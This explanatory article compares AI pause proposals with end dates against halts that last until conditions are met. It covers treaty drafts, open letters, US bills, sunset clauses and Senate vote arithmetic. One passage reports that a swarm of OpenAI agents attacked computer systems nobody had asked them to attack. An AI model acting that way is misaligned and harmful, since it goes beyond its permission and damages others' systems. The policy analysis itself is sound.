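# AI pauses with an end date and AI halts that last until conditions are met

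## How does a pause with an end date differ from a halt that waits for conditions?

An AI pause is a period in which companies or governments stop developing AI systems more capable than those that already exist. Most proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. They would let people keep using existing models. Some proposals call for a fixed-duration pause, which ends on a date set in advance unless someone renews it. Others call for a condition-based halt, which has no end date and lasts until stated conditions are met, such as independent testers certifying that development can safely resume.

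### What a pause would restrict, and why people propose one

Proposals for a pause or halt usually target compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and a government can cap that number. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The cap is low enough that the makers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 could not legally repeat its training run, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. To make the cap enforceable, the draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent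 of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

Under a compute ceiling, models below the limit would still improve through better training data and algorithms, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit some research, including work on more efficient training methods and faster chips.

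Other proposals restrict what companies do with a new model after training it. Companies now use their own models to help build the next ones, and a rule can slow that process. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) includes a waiting period that would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This is a form of pacing, which slows AI progress without stopping it. The same group also describes a full pause, in which companies would use all their compute to serve customers with existing models, but regards it as a stopgap until rules that allow training to resume are ready.

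People who want to delay AI development mainly worry that AI will improve faster than people can learn to control it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that the companies may be close to automating AI research and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a pause or a milder measure, but they did not ask for a pause itself.

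Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI's growing role in building its successors, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them, and that extra time is worth far more now. Even so, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for legal speed limits instead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project that AI research should pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

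### Three questions that tell the designs apart

Two pauses can forbid the same training runs and still be different measures. The difference lies in the answers to three questions, which the table lists along with what happens if no one acts.

| | Fixed-duration pause | Condition-based halt |
|---|---|---|
| What ends it? | The arrival of the date | A finding or decision that the stated condition holds |
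| Who must act to keep it? | Whoever has the power to renew it, such as a legislature or the parties to a treaty | Nobody |
| Who must act to end it? | Nobody, once the date arrives | Whoever judges the condition, or whoever can repeal the measure |
| What if nobody decides anything? | Development may resume | Development stays stopped |

Most of the debate over the two designs is about the default outcome, shown in the last row. Supporters of a fixed-duration pause have to assemble a new majority or a new agreement if they want it to continue. Under a condition-based halt, people who want development to resume have to show that the exit condition, the stated fact or decision that must come first, has been met.

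A legislature keeps its ordinary power to repeal either kind of measure. It can repeal a 180-day pause on day 40, or a condition-based halt whether or not anyone has met the condition.

A halt does not have to end all at once when a condition is met. Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the compute limit by one step, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement permanently. Finke expects a series of gradual increases in the limit.

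### Sunset, review and withdrawal clauses

A pause with an end date can use an existing legal device, the sunset clause, under which a law or agreement lapses on a set date unless someone renews it. According to the UK Parliament's glossary entry *Sunset clause*, drafters include one when they think Parliament should have the chance to decide on a law's merits again after a fixed period. Even a widely approved law lapses unless lawmakers formally renew it, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026).

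A review clause is weaker than a sunset clause. It requires someone to re-examine a measure at a set time, but whatever the reviewers find, the measure stays in force until someone with the power to change it does so. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review Clauses in EU Legislation* (2018) classes provisions for review, evaluation and reporting as review clauses. In Britain, the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) list sunset provisions and review provisions separately among those that ministers may put into regulations. Such a review provision may require someone to consider whether a rule's objectives remain appropriate and whether there is another way to achieve them.

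People confuse the two because legislatures often use them together. Researchers at the Mercatus Center describe American sunset clauses that end an agency on a set date unless the legislature extends its life. Before then, the agency has to justify its existence in a review, which carries weight because the agency will otherwise expire.

Treaties also include a withdrawal clause, which lets one party leave, usually after a notice period, while the treaty continues for everyone else. The draft by Scher and colleagues is of "unlimited duration", so it has no sunset clause, but it has review and withdrawal clauses. Under the review clause, a conference meets every three years. The withdrawal clause lets a country leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

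The ban would therefore continue even if a review conference reached no agreement. Withdrawal would legally free only the country that left, and under this draft only partly. That country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. If it tried to build superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, the remaining parties could still act against it, by force if necessary. The drafters included these restrictions because they fear that one departure could lead to others.

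If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, international law's default rules still apply. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets the parties end any treaty at any time if they all consent. If the treaty has no exit provisions, a single country may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A narrow exception also covers a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw.

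### The same pause on day 181

Suppose a bill to ban training runs above a certain size has two versions that differ in a single sentence. Under the 180-day version, the ban lapses after 180 days unless the legislature renews it. Under the certification version, the ban holds until five of the seven outside evaluators on a panel certify that larger runs are safe.

For the first 180 days the two laws forbid the same things, but people might behave differently under them. Finke notes that developers who are confident a limit will lapse can use the time until then to prepare a larger effort for the day after. If a halt lasts until a condition is met, companies with money at stake would work to meet that condition, whatever its original purpose.

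Both groups of decision-makers could also fail to decide. One chamber of the legislature might vote to extend the ban while the other never votes on it. The evaluators might split, with four thinking larger runs are safe and three thinking they are not.

On day 181, after the 180-day ban has ended, a company can start a training run of any size without asking anyone, and the three worried evaluators can only object in public. Under the certification version, the same run would still be illegal because the four evaluators who think it is safe are one vote short. Nobody with authority has concluded in either case that larger runs are safe or dangerous, and the outcomes differ because of how the rule was worded half a year earlier.

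The difference between the two bans disappears when the legislature can act. A legislature with enough votes to extend the 180-day ban would renew it, and one with enough votes to end the certification ban could repeal it without waiting for the panel, although renewal and repeal may require different numbers of votes.

The evaluators' agreement affects when a ban ends only if the law says it does. If all seven were satisfied on day 60, the certification ban would end four months before the 180-day one, so a halt with no end date can be shorter than a pause with one. The 180-day ban would lapse the morning after day 180 even if all seven were alarmed, unless the legislature acted.

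### Labels that mislead

A measure called a pause may have no end date. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked AI labs to pause for "at least 6 months", which sets a minimum but no end. The institute soon dropped the words "at least". Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described a pause "for 6 months", and in September it published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

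A halt that waits for conditions may not have to end when they are met. In 2025 the institute released a statement headed *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, along with strong public buy-in. This wording makes consensus and buy-in necessary for lifting the ban but not sufficient, so nobody would have to lift it once both existed.

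The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate, is harder to classify. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, but not the training of models in existing ones. The moratorium would last until Congress enacts laws ensuring, among other things, that the government approves AI products before release and that workers share in the gains from AI. One of those laws must also contain a provision that "expressly terminates" the moratorium.

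The AI Data Center Moratorium Act has no end date, although its sponsors' offices have called it a ["[S20|reasonable pause]"] and a "temporary prohibition" (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

The moratorium would end only if Congress passed an act ending it, as with any ordinary permanent law. The listed goals would not bind a later Congress, which could end the moratorium with a one-line provision without meeting any of them. The moratorium would continue if Congress met every goal but left out the provision terminating it.

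### Two fears

One fear is that a pause with an end date will end before the danger has passed. In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander (2023) reviewed a debate among people who all considered AI dangerous and found none who would argue for a simple six-month pause. Many expected that companies would need longer than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, and that everyone would be roughly where they had started when the pause ended. The Future of Life Institute conceded at the time that the coordination it hoped for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

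People disagree about how much more time is needed to reduce the risk. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could reduce it greatly. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, and Scher and colleagues allow for decades. A two-year pause might be enough if Amodei is right but would be far too short if Lifland is. Whoever sets the end date has to choose it before anyone knows how long is needed.

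The opposite fear is that an undated halt will never end. In the debate that Alexander reviewed, Matthew Barnett warned that a pause might be hard to control once it began, and pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, including the one on above-ground nuclear tests. Nora Belrose expected the question of when to lift a pause to become a culture war, almost detached from the state of safety research. Some people want permanent limits, however. Finke cites a proposal never to develop AI beyond certain levels of capability, and an agreement on those terms would need no exit condition.

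Alexander doubted that any pause could last forever, since training keeps getting cheaper and may one day be possible on a laptop. Alexander still worried somewhat that one might, because people a century ago would hardly have believed that California could nearly ban new houses. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, and the chance of civilisation dying or collapsing within 100 years without AI at more than 50 percent. Based on those guesses, Alexander favoured short, carefully tailored pauses and opposed a permanent stop.

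## What have proposals to pause AI said about how the pause would end?

People who propose AI pauses usually write much more about what should stop than about how it would start again. They may cover the end of the pause in a single phrase, such as "at least" or "not lifted before", and that phrase can determine whether developers may resume on their own or must wait for someone's decision.

### The six-month letter

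On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The 31,810 people who eventually signed it wanted this voluntary pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, but the letter did not say when the moratorium should end.

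The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" proposed that labs and independent experts use a pause of at least six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed the protocols would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also work with policymakers on new regulators, the tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. But the letter did not make any of this a condition for resuming. A lab could have paused for six months, resumed with no protocols in place, and still met the letter's minimum.

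The letter's signatories wrote that people should develop powerful AI systems only once "we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. This reads more like an exit condition than an end date, but they did not say who would have to be confident or connect this standard to the six months.

In the FAQ where it dropped the words "at least", the Future of Life Institute presented the pause's short length as an advantage. It told people who worried about other countries catching up that six months was too short for that. It hoped that competing companies would use the time to coordinate, and that the letter would build political support for regulation that would take longer. A pause with that purpose only has to last long enough to get other work started, so the institute could set its length without knowing when that work would finish.

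No lab paused, but in September 2023 the Future of Life Institute announced that the letter was about to expire. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that AI companies admitted the potential need for a pause but would not say when or how a slowdown might happen. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, said there had been plenty of talk, but no new laws had passed and no major company had committed to being open about its training data. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was happier with the result. He had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and to see how people responded, and he found the response "mindblowing".

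None of the eight signatories whom the institute quoted asked for another six months. Half a year after calling for a six-month pause, the institute itself recommended that governments register large accumulations of computing power, audit AI systems and license their deployment. Developers would get a licence only after proving their systems safe, however long that took. The licensing rule would apply to deploying AI systems, not to training them.

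Amodei later argued against a 2023 pause on the grounds that the models of that period could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He said that slowing down to study their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Amodei's objection is strong against the letter's request for technical safety protocols, since researchers had little to test them on, but weaker against the part about government. Legislators did not need a more capable model to set up a regulator or decide who pays when an AI system causes harm. He now counts public deliberation among the benefits of going more slowly.

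### An indefinite halt

A week after the letter appeared, Yudkowsky (2023), one of the best-known writers on AI risk, explained in the *TIME* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* why he had not signed it. He agreed that a six-month moratorium would be better than none but thought the signatories were asking for too little. He called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted governments to cap the computing power used in any training run and to lower the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient, whereas under most other proposals the limits would loosen with time.

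An indefinite halt has no set end date, but it can still end. Yudkowsky wrote that it had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. That suggests a halt of 30 years or more, ending when the safety problem is solved. But he did not propose a test for deciding whether it had been solved, or anyone to apply one.

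He left out an end date because, he argued, if people build superhuman AI and get its safety wrong on the first try, everyone dies and nobody can learn from the mistake. On that view, lifting the halt too early would be far worse than lifting it too late, which would only cause delay. People who think disaster is less likely, or that a world without advanced AI has serious dangers of its own, have more reason to ask how an indefinite halt would end.

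### Halts that wait for agreement

More than 134,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, about four times as many as signed the 2023 letter. The statement calls for a ban that would last until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in. Both conditions depend on what people believe rather than directly on test results. Scientists would also have to agree that superintelligence would be safe before anyone was allowed to build it.

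The statement is a single sentence, so lawmakers would have to fill in many details. It doesn't specify what share of scientists would count as a consensus, how much public support would count as strong, or which organisation would decide. Two signatories could look at the same survey of researchers and disagree about whether the ban should end, with no procedure for settling the matter.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, wrote their draft treaty partly to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice. They intend it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest that the conditions for lifting the restrictions might include:

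- a strong research field in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, with a record of success lasting years
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI
- a single, globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution.

World leaders might add other conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues say the details remain open to debate. They discuss these conditions in their commentary on the treaty, but the draft articles on revising and leaving the treaty don't mention them.

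Legally ending the halt requires an amendment, which the treaty's Executive Council must adopt by consensus. The United States and China would be the Council's first members. Either country could therefore keep the halt in force even after the other's scientists had met every suggested condition. They could also agree to lift the halt without meeting any of the conditions. Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the treaty. They propose a quicker process for smaller changes, in which a technical body would test new models and could adjust the compute thresholds, subject to the Council's veto.

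They also argue that the halt should be able to last for decades. They say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. They would rather have an agreement that permits a long halt, since world leaders could later decide that a shorter one was acceptable. But under their consensus rule, if only one of the two governments came to prefer a shorter halt, it would have to persuade the other.

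Scher and colleagues think that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would want years to deal with other problems, including misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power. Using the halt to address these problems too may win support from people who do not worry about losing control of AI, but it also makes the halt harder to end, because people can point to any of them as unsolved.

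Scher and colleagues considered the objection that a short pause would be enough because AI systems could soon do the alignment research. They replied that the first such systems might be too weak to solve the problem, and that more capable ones might be misaligned and so unsafe to rely on. People who expect AI to speed up safety research can accept a fairly early end date, while those who do not will want a halt that can run for decades.

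The treaty could also end before its conditions are met. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might come to fear a secret AI project more than they value the agreement, and abandon the treaty to build superintelligence first. Their draft includes inspections and penalties meant to prevent this, but they say it is hard to predict how well these would work.

### Two bills in Congress

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement in its opening section, but it does not adopt either one's terms for ending a halt. Under the U.S. Senate text, the moratorium would last until new laws are passed, and the text includes a long list of what those laws must achieve.

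Only some of the conditions for ending the moratorium concern the dangers of AI, so it could continue even if researchers solved every safety problem. The government would have to review AI products before release and check, among other things, that they do not threaten "the future of humanity". But the laws would also have to ensure that new data centres do not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, that they create union jobs and receive no subsidies, and that nearby communities can reject them.

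The word "ensure" makes the requirement hard to meet, since few laws can guarantee what will happen to the price of electricity. The moratorium section lets the Secretary of Energy demand documents and inspect sites, but it does not assign anyone to decide whether a new law is good enough, so Congress would judge its own work.

The same bill would also require the Secretary of Commerce, from the day the act took effect, to block exports of chips and other computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The export ban would end for a country only after it passed such laws, even if the domestic moratorium had already ended.

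In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill aimed directly at AI development. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. The ban has no exit condition, so only a later act of Congress could remove it. The pause would last until a new federal regulator is "up and running" and has established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems.

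It is easier to check whether an agency has opened and published rules than whether scientists have reached a consensus. But an agency could open and publish rules without anyone having learned how to control advanced AI. A president could let development resume by quickly appointing officials and having them issue weak rules, or keep it stopped by leaving the posts empty. Congress could also keep it stopped by refusing to fund the agency. The sponsors require rules that "ensure safe and secure development", which might give critics of weak rules an argument in court.

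After the pause ended, the permanent ban on superintelligence would still limit what companies could build. Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The new agency could therefore approve only systems below that level. Anyone who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Congress under Republican control.

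### A restart in 2040

The most detailed plan with a restart date is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a fictional scenario with a policy purpose, published in July 2026 under the name Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree on a deal in 2029. From 2030 to 2035 they hold AI capabilities to about the level of the best human experts. In 2035 they begin a full five-year pause on raising capabilities, and in 2040 they let development resume and continue to superintelligence. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the scenario.

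Rodriguez and Cox, who presented the plan for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describe the extra decade as a time for solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely, while keeping the process reversible. The plan is written as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, its subtitle is "The least bad plan we currently know of."

The scenario's writers can choose 2040 as the year in which their characters finish the safety work. Real governments, however, would have to sign an agreement in 2029 without knowing how the work would stand in 2040, and they would have to specify whether the pause should lapse or continue if researchers were late. The AI Futures Project does not regard its timetable as the only reasonable one. One of its researchers described a longer halt, which the group calls Plan S, as a serious proposal that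 "might even be better than Plan A".

Lifland wants a pause while the United States negotiates with China. If the talks succeeded, the international agreement would replace the pause. If they failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China.

Lifland says what should happen if a pause does not achieve its purpose, which most of the other proposals leave out. Someone in the US government would have to decide that the talks had failed. Companies losing money would have a reason to push for that decision early, while negotiators would have one to delay it.

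### Waiting periods

Amodei rejects pausing, but he wants a law requiring a waiting period with an end date whenever a company trains a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones. As Lifland quotes the proposal, the period would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", shorter than the AI Futures Project's nine months, and a qualified agency could increase it substantially.

Such a rule restricts how a company uses a finished model but does not stop training. If a company finishes training a model on 1 March and the waiting period is 60 days, its researchers may not use the new model to write code or design experiments for the next one until 30 April. They may begin training the next model on 2 March, as long as they rely on their own work and on older models. The company may also sell the new model during the waiting period, unless another law prevents it. On 30 April the restriction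 ends, and the company may use the model to develop its successor without anyone's permission.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) predicts a delay of months rather than years because companies would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. Research would slow only to the extent that the newest model is better at it than the one before.

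The law would remain in force until Congress repealed it, and each qualifying model would start a new waiting period with its own end date. Each model would become available for research on schedule unless the agency acted to keep it out of use for longer. Amodei's wording sets no maximum, so an agency that was worried enough could hold a model back for a very long time. Someone would also have to decide which models have "significantly greater capabilities". A company that improved its models in many small steps could argue that no single step was large enough to start a waiting period.

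Amodei has separately proposed letting the government block a company from training a frontier model, or from using it internally, if this posed an unacceptable risk to the public. The government would have to follow a defined administrative process. The block would have no set length, so it resembles a condition-based halt aimed at one company or one model.

Anthropic is voluntarily trying a shorter waiting period, which Amodei calls an experiment. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable (commitment quoted in Häggström, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). No law requires the trial,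 so Anthropic can lengthen it or drop it. The company also delayed one large training run by six weeks, although, as Lifland notes, its research continued.

Häggström finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate and objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer period unless competitors do the same. Häggström argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei's two main reasons for carrying on are that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a condition for starting a halt, not for ending one, and Anthropic would judge whether it was met.

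### The exits compared

In the table, "not stated" means that the proposal leaves the point open. A legislature could also repeal any measure that depends on its own laws.

| Proposal | What stops | What ends it | Who decides | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter (2023), voluntary pause | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | The passing of at least six months, or six months in the FAQ | Each lab | Labs may resume after six months |
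| The same letter, government moratorium | The same training | Not stated | Governments | Not stated |
| Yudkowsky (2023) | New large training runs worldwide | Not stated | Not stated | The halt continues |
| Statement on superintelligence (2025) | Development of superintelligence | A decision to lift the ban, but not before scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not stated | The ban continues |
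| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty (2025) | Training runs above 10^24 FLOP and some AI research | An amendment to the treaty | The Executive Council, by consensus | The halt continues |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (2026) | Building and upgrading of AI data centres | Laws that meet the listed goals, one of which expressly ends the moratorium | Congress | The moratorium continues |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026), permanent ban | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Repeal only | Congress | The ban continues |
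| The same act, temporary pause | Development of other advanced AI | A working agency with rules and a process for reviewing models | The new agency, if the president staffs it and Congress funds it | The pause continues |
| Plan A (2026) | Further growth in AI capabilities, from 2035 | A restart planned for 2040 | The American and Chinese governments | It depends on how they word the treaty |
| Lifland's pause during talks (2026) | AI research in the United States | A deal with China, or the failure of the talks | The American government | The pause continues |
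| Amodei's waiting period (2026) | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | The passing of 60 to 90 days, unless an agency sets a longer period | The agency | The company may use the model |
| Anthropic's own trial (2026) | The same use, at Anthropic only | The passing of 14 days | Anthropic | Anthropic may use the model |

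## How does an expiry date change who has to act?

Changing a law takes the agreement of several people or bodies, any of which can block the change. Political scientists call them veto players. For an American federal law, they include the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, whose veto Congress can override only with two-thirds majorities in both chambers. A committee chair can also stop a bill by never scheduling it. George Tsebelis, who developed the theory, argued that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move apart.

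Whether a pause has an expiry date determines which side must win over every veto player. Supporters of a fixed-duration pause need all of them to agree to renew it, while opponents need only one to refuse. Supporters of an open-ended halt can keep it in place as long as one veto player stays on their side.

Formally, temporary and permanent laws differ only in this default rule. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argued that the difference is still large because passing any law takes so much effort. Gersen separated the effort of enacting a law from the effort of maintaining it, which means defending it against repeal. Supporters of a temporary law have to pass it again each time it expires, while supporters of a permanent law only have to block its repeal, which is almost certainly easier.

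In return, supporters may face less opposition between deadlines. Opponents of a three-year law have little reason to fight for repeal in the second year if they can block its renewal more easily in the third. If the law runs for ten years, both sides will at first behave as though it were permanent. Gersen could not say which kind of law takes more effort overall. A one-year AI pause would probably bring one concentrated fight near the deadline, while opponents of an undated halt could try to repeal it in any year.

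In 1789, the first U.S. Congress debated whether a law taxing imports should have an end date. Some members thought it unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry replied that without an end date, the president or a single house could block the repeal. Congress included the end date.

### Fifty-five senators

Most bills need 60 votes in the 100-member U.S. Senate, because a minority can otherwise prolong debate indefinitely and prevent a final vote. Any 41 senators can therefore block such a bill.

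Suppose a one-year AI pause is about to expire and 55 senators want to renew it. They are five votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, so the other 45 block the renewal bill and the pause lapses despite majority support. If Congress had instead passed an open-ended halt and 55 senators wanted to repeal it, the other 45 could block the repeal and the halt would continue.

The table gives the result for every level of support, assuming that all 100 senators vote and that the House and the president approve whatever the Senate passes.

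| Senators who want the halt to continue | Pause that has reached its end date | Open-ended halt |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | Congress renews it | It continues |
| 41 to 59 | It lapses | It continues |
| 40 or fewer | It lapses | Congress can repeal it |

The wording of the original law matters only in the middle row, but a closely divided Senate will usually be in that row. Either measure would have needed 60 votes to pass. If exactly 60 senators backed it, losing one supporter would be enough to end the pause at its expiry date, whereas 20 would have to change sides before Congress could repeal the open-ended halt.

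A presidential veto can make a pause with an end date harder to renew and a conditional halt harder to repeal. If the president vetoes a renewal, supporters of the pause need 67 senators and two-thirds of the House to override the veto. If the president vetoes a repeal, 34 senators are enough to preserve the halt.

The 60-vote threshold is a Senate rule, not part of the Constitution, and a majority of senators could change it. In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) stressed that Congress enforces its procedural rules on itself and sidesteps them when it wants to. The Senate can also pass budget bills by a simple majority through a regular exception called reconciliation. The Byrd Rule bars provisions in these bills that are mainly about something other than the budget, and a plain ban on large training runs would probably violate it.

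People drafting a pause could also make it easier to renew. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar, 2019) describes procedural devices that remove the threat of a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a bill by prolonging debate. If the original law guaranteed a simple-majority vote on renewal, 55 senators could extend the pause. The same guarantee for repeal would let 55 senators end an open-ended halt. Congress could not require, say, 75 votes for repeal, because under American constitutional doctrine one legislature cannot restrict the next one's power to undo its laws.

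### The odds of repeated renewal

A long halt made up of short terms needs many votes to renew it. Suppose each renewal has a 0.8 chance of success, independent of the others. A five-year halt with one-year terms needs four renewals, since the original law covers the first year, so its chance of lasting all five years is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. With six-month terms it needs nine renewals, and the chance falls to 0.13.

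If an open-ended halt has a 5 per cent chance of repeal each year, its chance of lasting five years is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 per cent. To match that, a halt with one-year terms would need a 94 per cent chance of being renewed each time, and one with six-month terms would need a 97 per cent chance.

These calculations treat each renewal as independent, but many of the same legislators would vote each time, so one successful renewal makes the next more likely. Suppose Congress is equally likely to contain a solid coalition, which always renews, or a shaky one, which renews 60 per cent of the time. The first renewal still has a 0.8 chance of success, but the chance of getting through four renewals rises from 0.41 to 0.56, and through nine from 0.13 to 0.51. If the same people always voted the same way, the number of renewals would make no difference, and the halt would have a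 0.8 chance of lasting five years, slightly better than the open-ended one.

Using 0.8 for both term lengths also exaggerates the difference between them. Less can change in six months than in a year, so a renewal vote after six months should be more likely to succeed. If two six-month renewals together were as likely to succeed as one annual renewal, the probability of all nine six-month renewals succeeding would be 0.37, close to the 0.41 for annual terms.

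Other dependencies make a pause less likely to last. Support may fall as its costs add up, or an election may replace much of the coalition behind it at once. An election can also raise the yearly chance of repealing an open-ended halt far above 5 per cent.

Oh (2015) pointed out in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* that people's expectations of renewal matter as much as renewal itself. A company that thinks a pause has a 41 per cent chance of lasting five years has good reason to keep its training teams together and its chip orders open. If it put the chance at 77 per cent, it might move some of its training staff to other work.

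### Duration as a price

Supporters of a pause usually accept a sunset, even if it makes the pause fragile, because they cannot pass anything longer. Opponents have less to lose from a temporary measure, so fewer of them will fight it.

Gersen set out how to calculate what a law is worth to the people who benefit from it. Let v be the benefit in one year, and let δ be the value today of a benefit worth 1 next year. If nobody ever repeals a permanent law, it is worth v + δv + δ²v + …, or v/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.9, that is 10v. A ten-year law that nobody extends is worth about 6.5v, and a five-year law about 4.1v. The same calculation applies to opponents' losses, so cutting the term from ten years to five reduces those losses by 37 per cent.

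In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to win votes this way. They proposed a moratorium on state AI laws, which would have restricted state governments rather than AI developers. The House passed a ten-year version as part of a large budget bill. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*, Senator Ted Cruz and colleagues renamed it a "temporary pause" and made it a condition for extra federal broadband funding, which got it past the Byrd Rule. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

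Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who opposed the moratorium, that cut its term to five years. StateScoop reported that the compromise would also have spared some state laws, such as those protecting children online. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal and proposed deleting the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, then passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50.

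Shortening the moratorium to five years did not answer the main objections. Some Republicans thought their states already had valuable AI rules, and some disliked putting popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). The shorter version would still have suspended many of those rules and threatened the same grants.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan shortened the proposed term again, releasing a bipartisan draft that would override state laws for only three years, and only laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called even this a "generational mistake" because states need to respond to a fast-moving technology. Stan (2026)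 reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September, Senate negotiators were combining an override of state laws with a federal power to block unsafe models. The three proposals differed in scope as well as length, so nobody can tell how many votes the shorter terms alone would have gained.

Carson's point about speed suggests why shortening a term may reduce opposition less in AI policy than elsewhere. Someone who thinks the next two years matter far more than the following eight will discount the future steeply. With δ at 0.5 instead of 0.9, cutting a term from ten years to five lowers its discounted burden by only 3 per cent. An AI company that expects to win or lose its market within two years would resist a five-year pause almost as hard as a permanent one, so supporters would have to offer a term of months to soften its opposition.

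Gersen warned that legislators may give a bill little thought because it is temporary, then renew it without the scrutiny a permanent law would have received at the start.

### Forced review and new information

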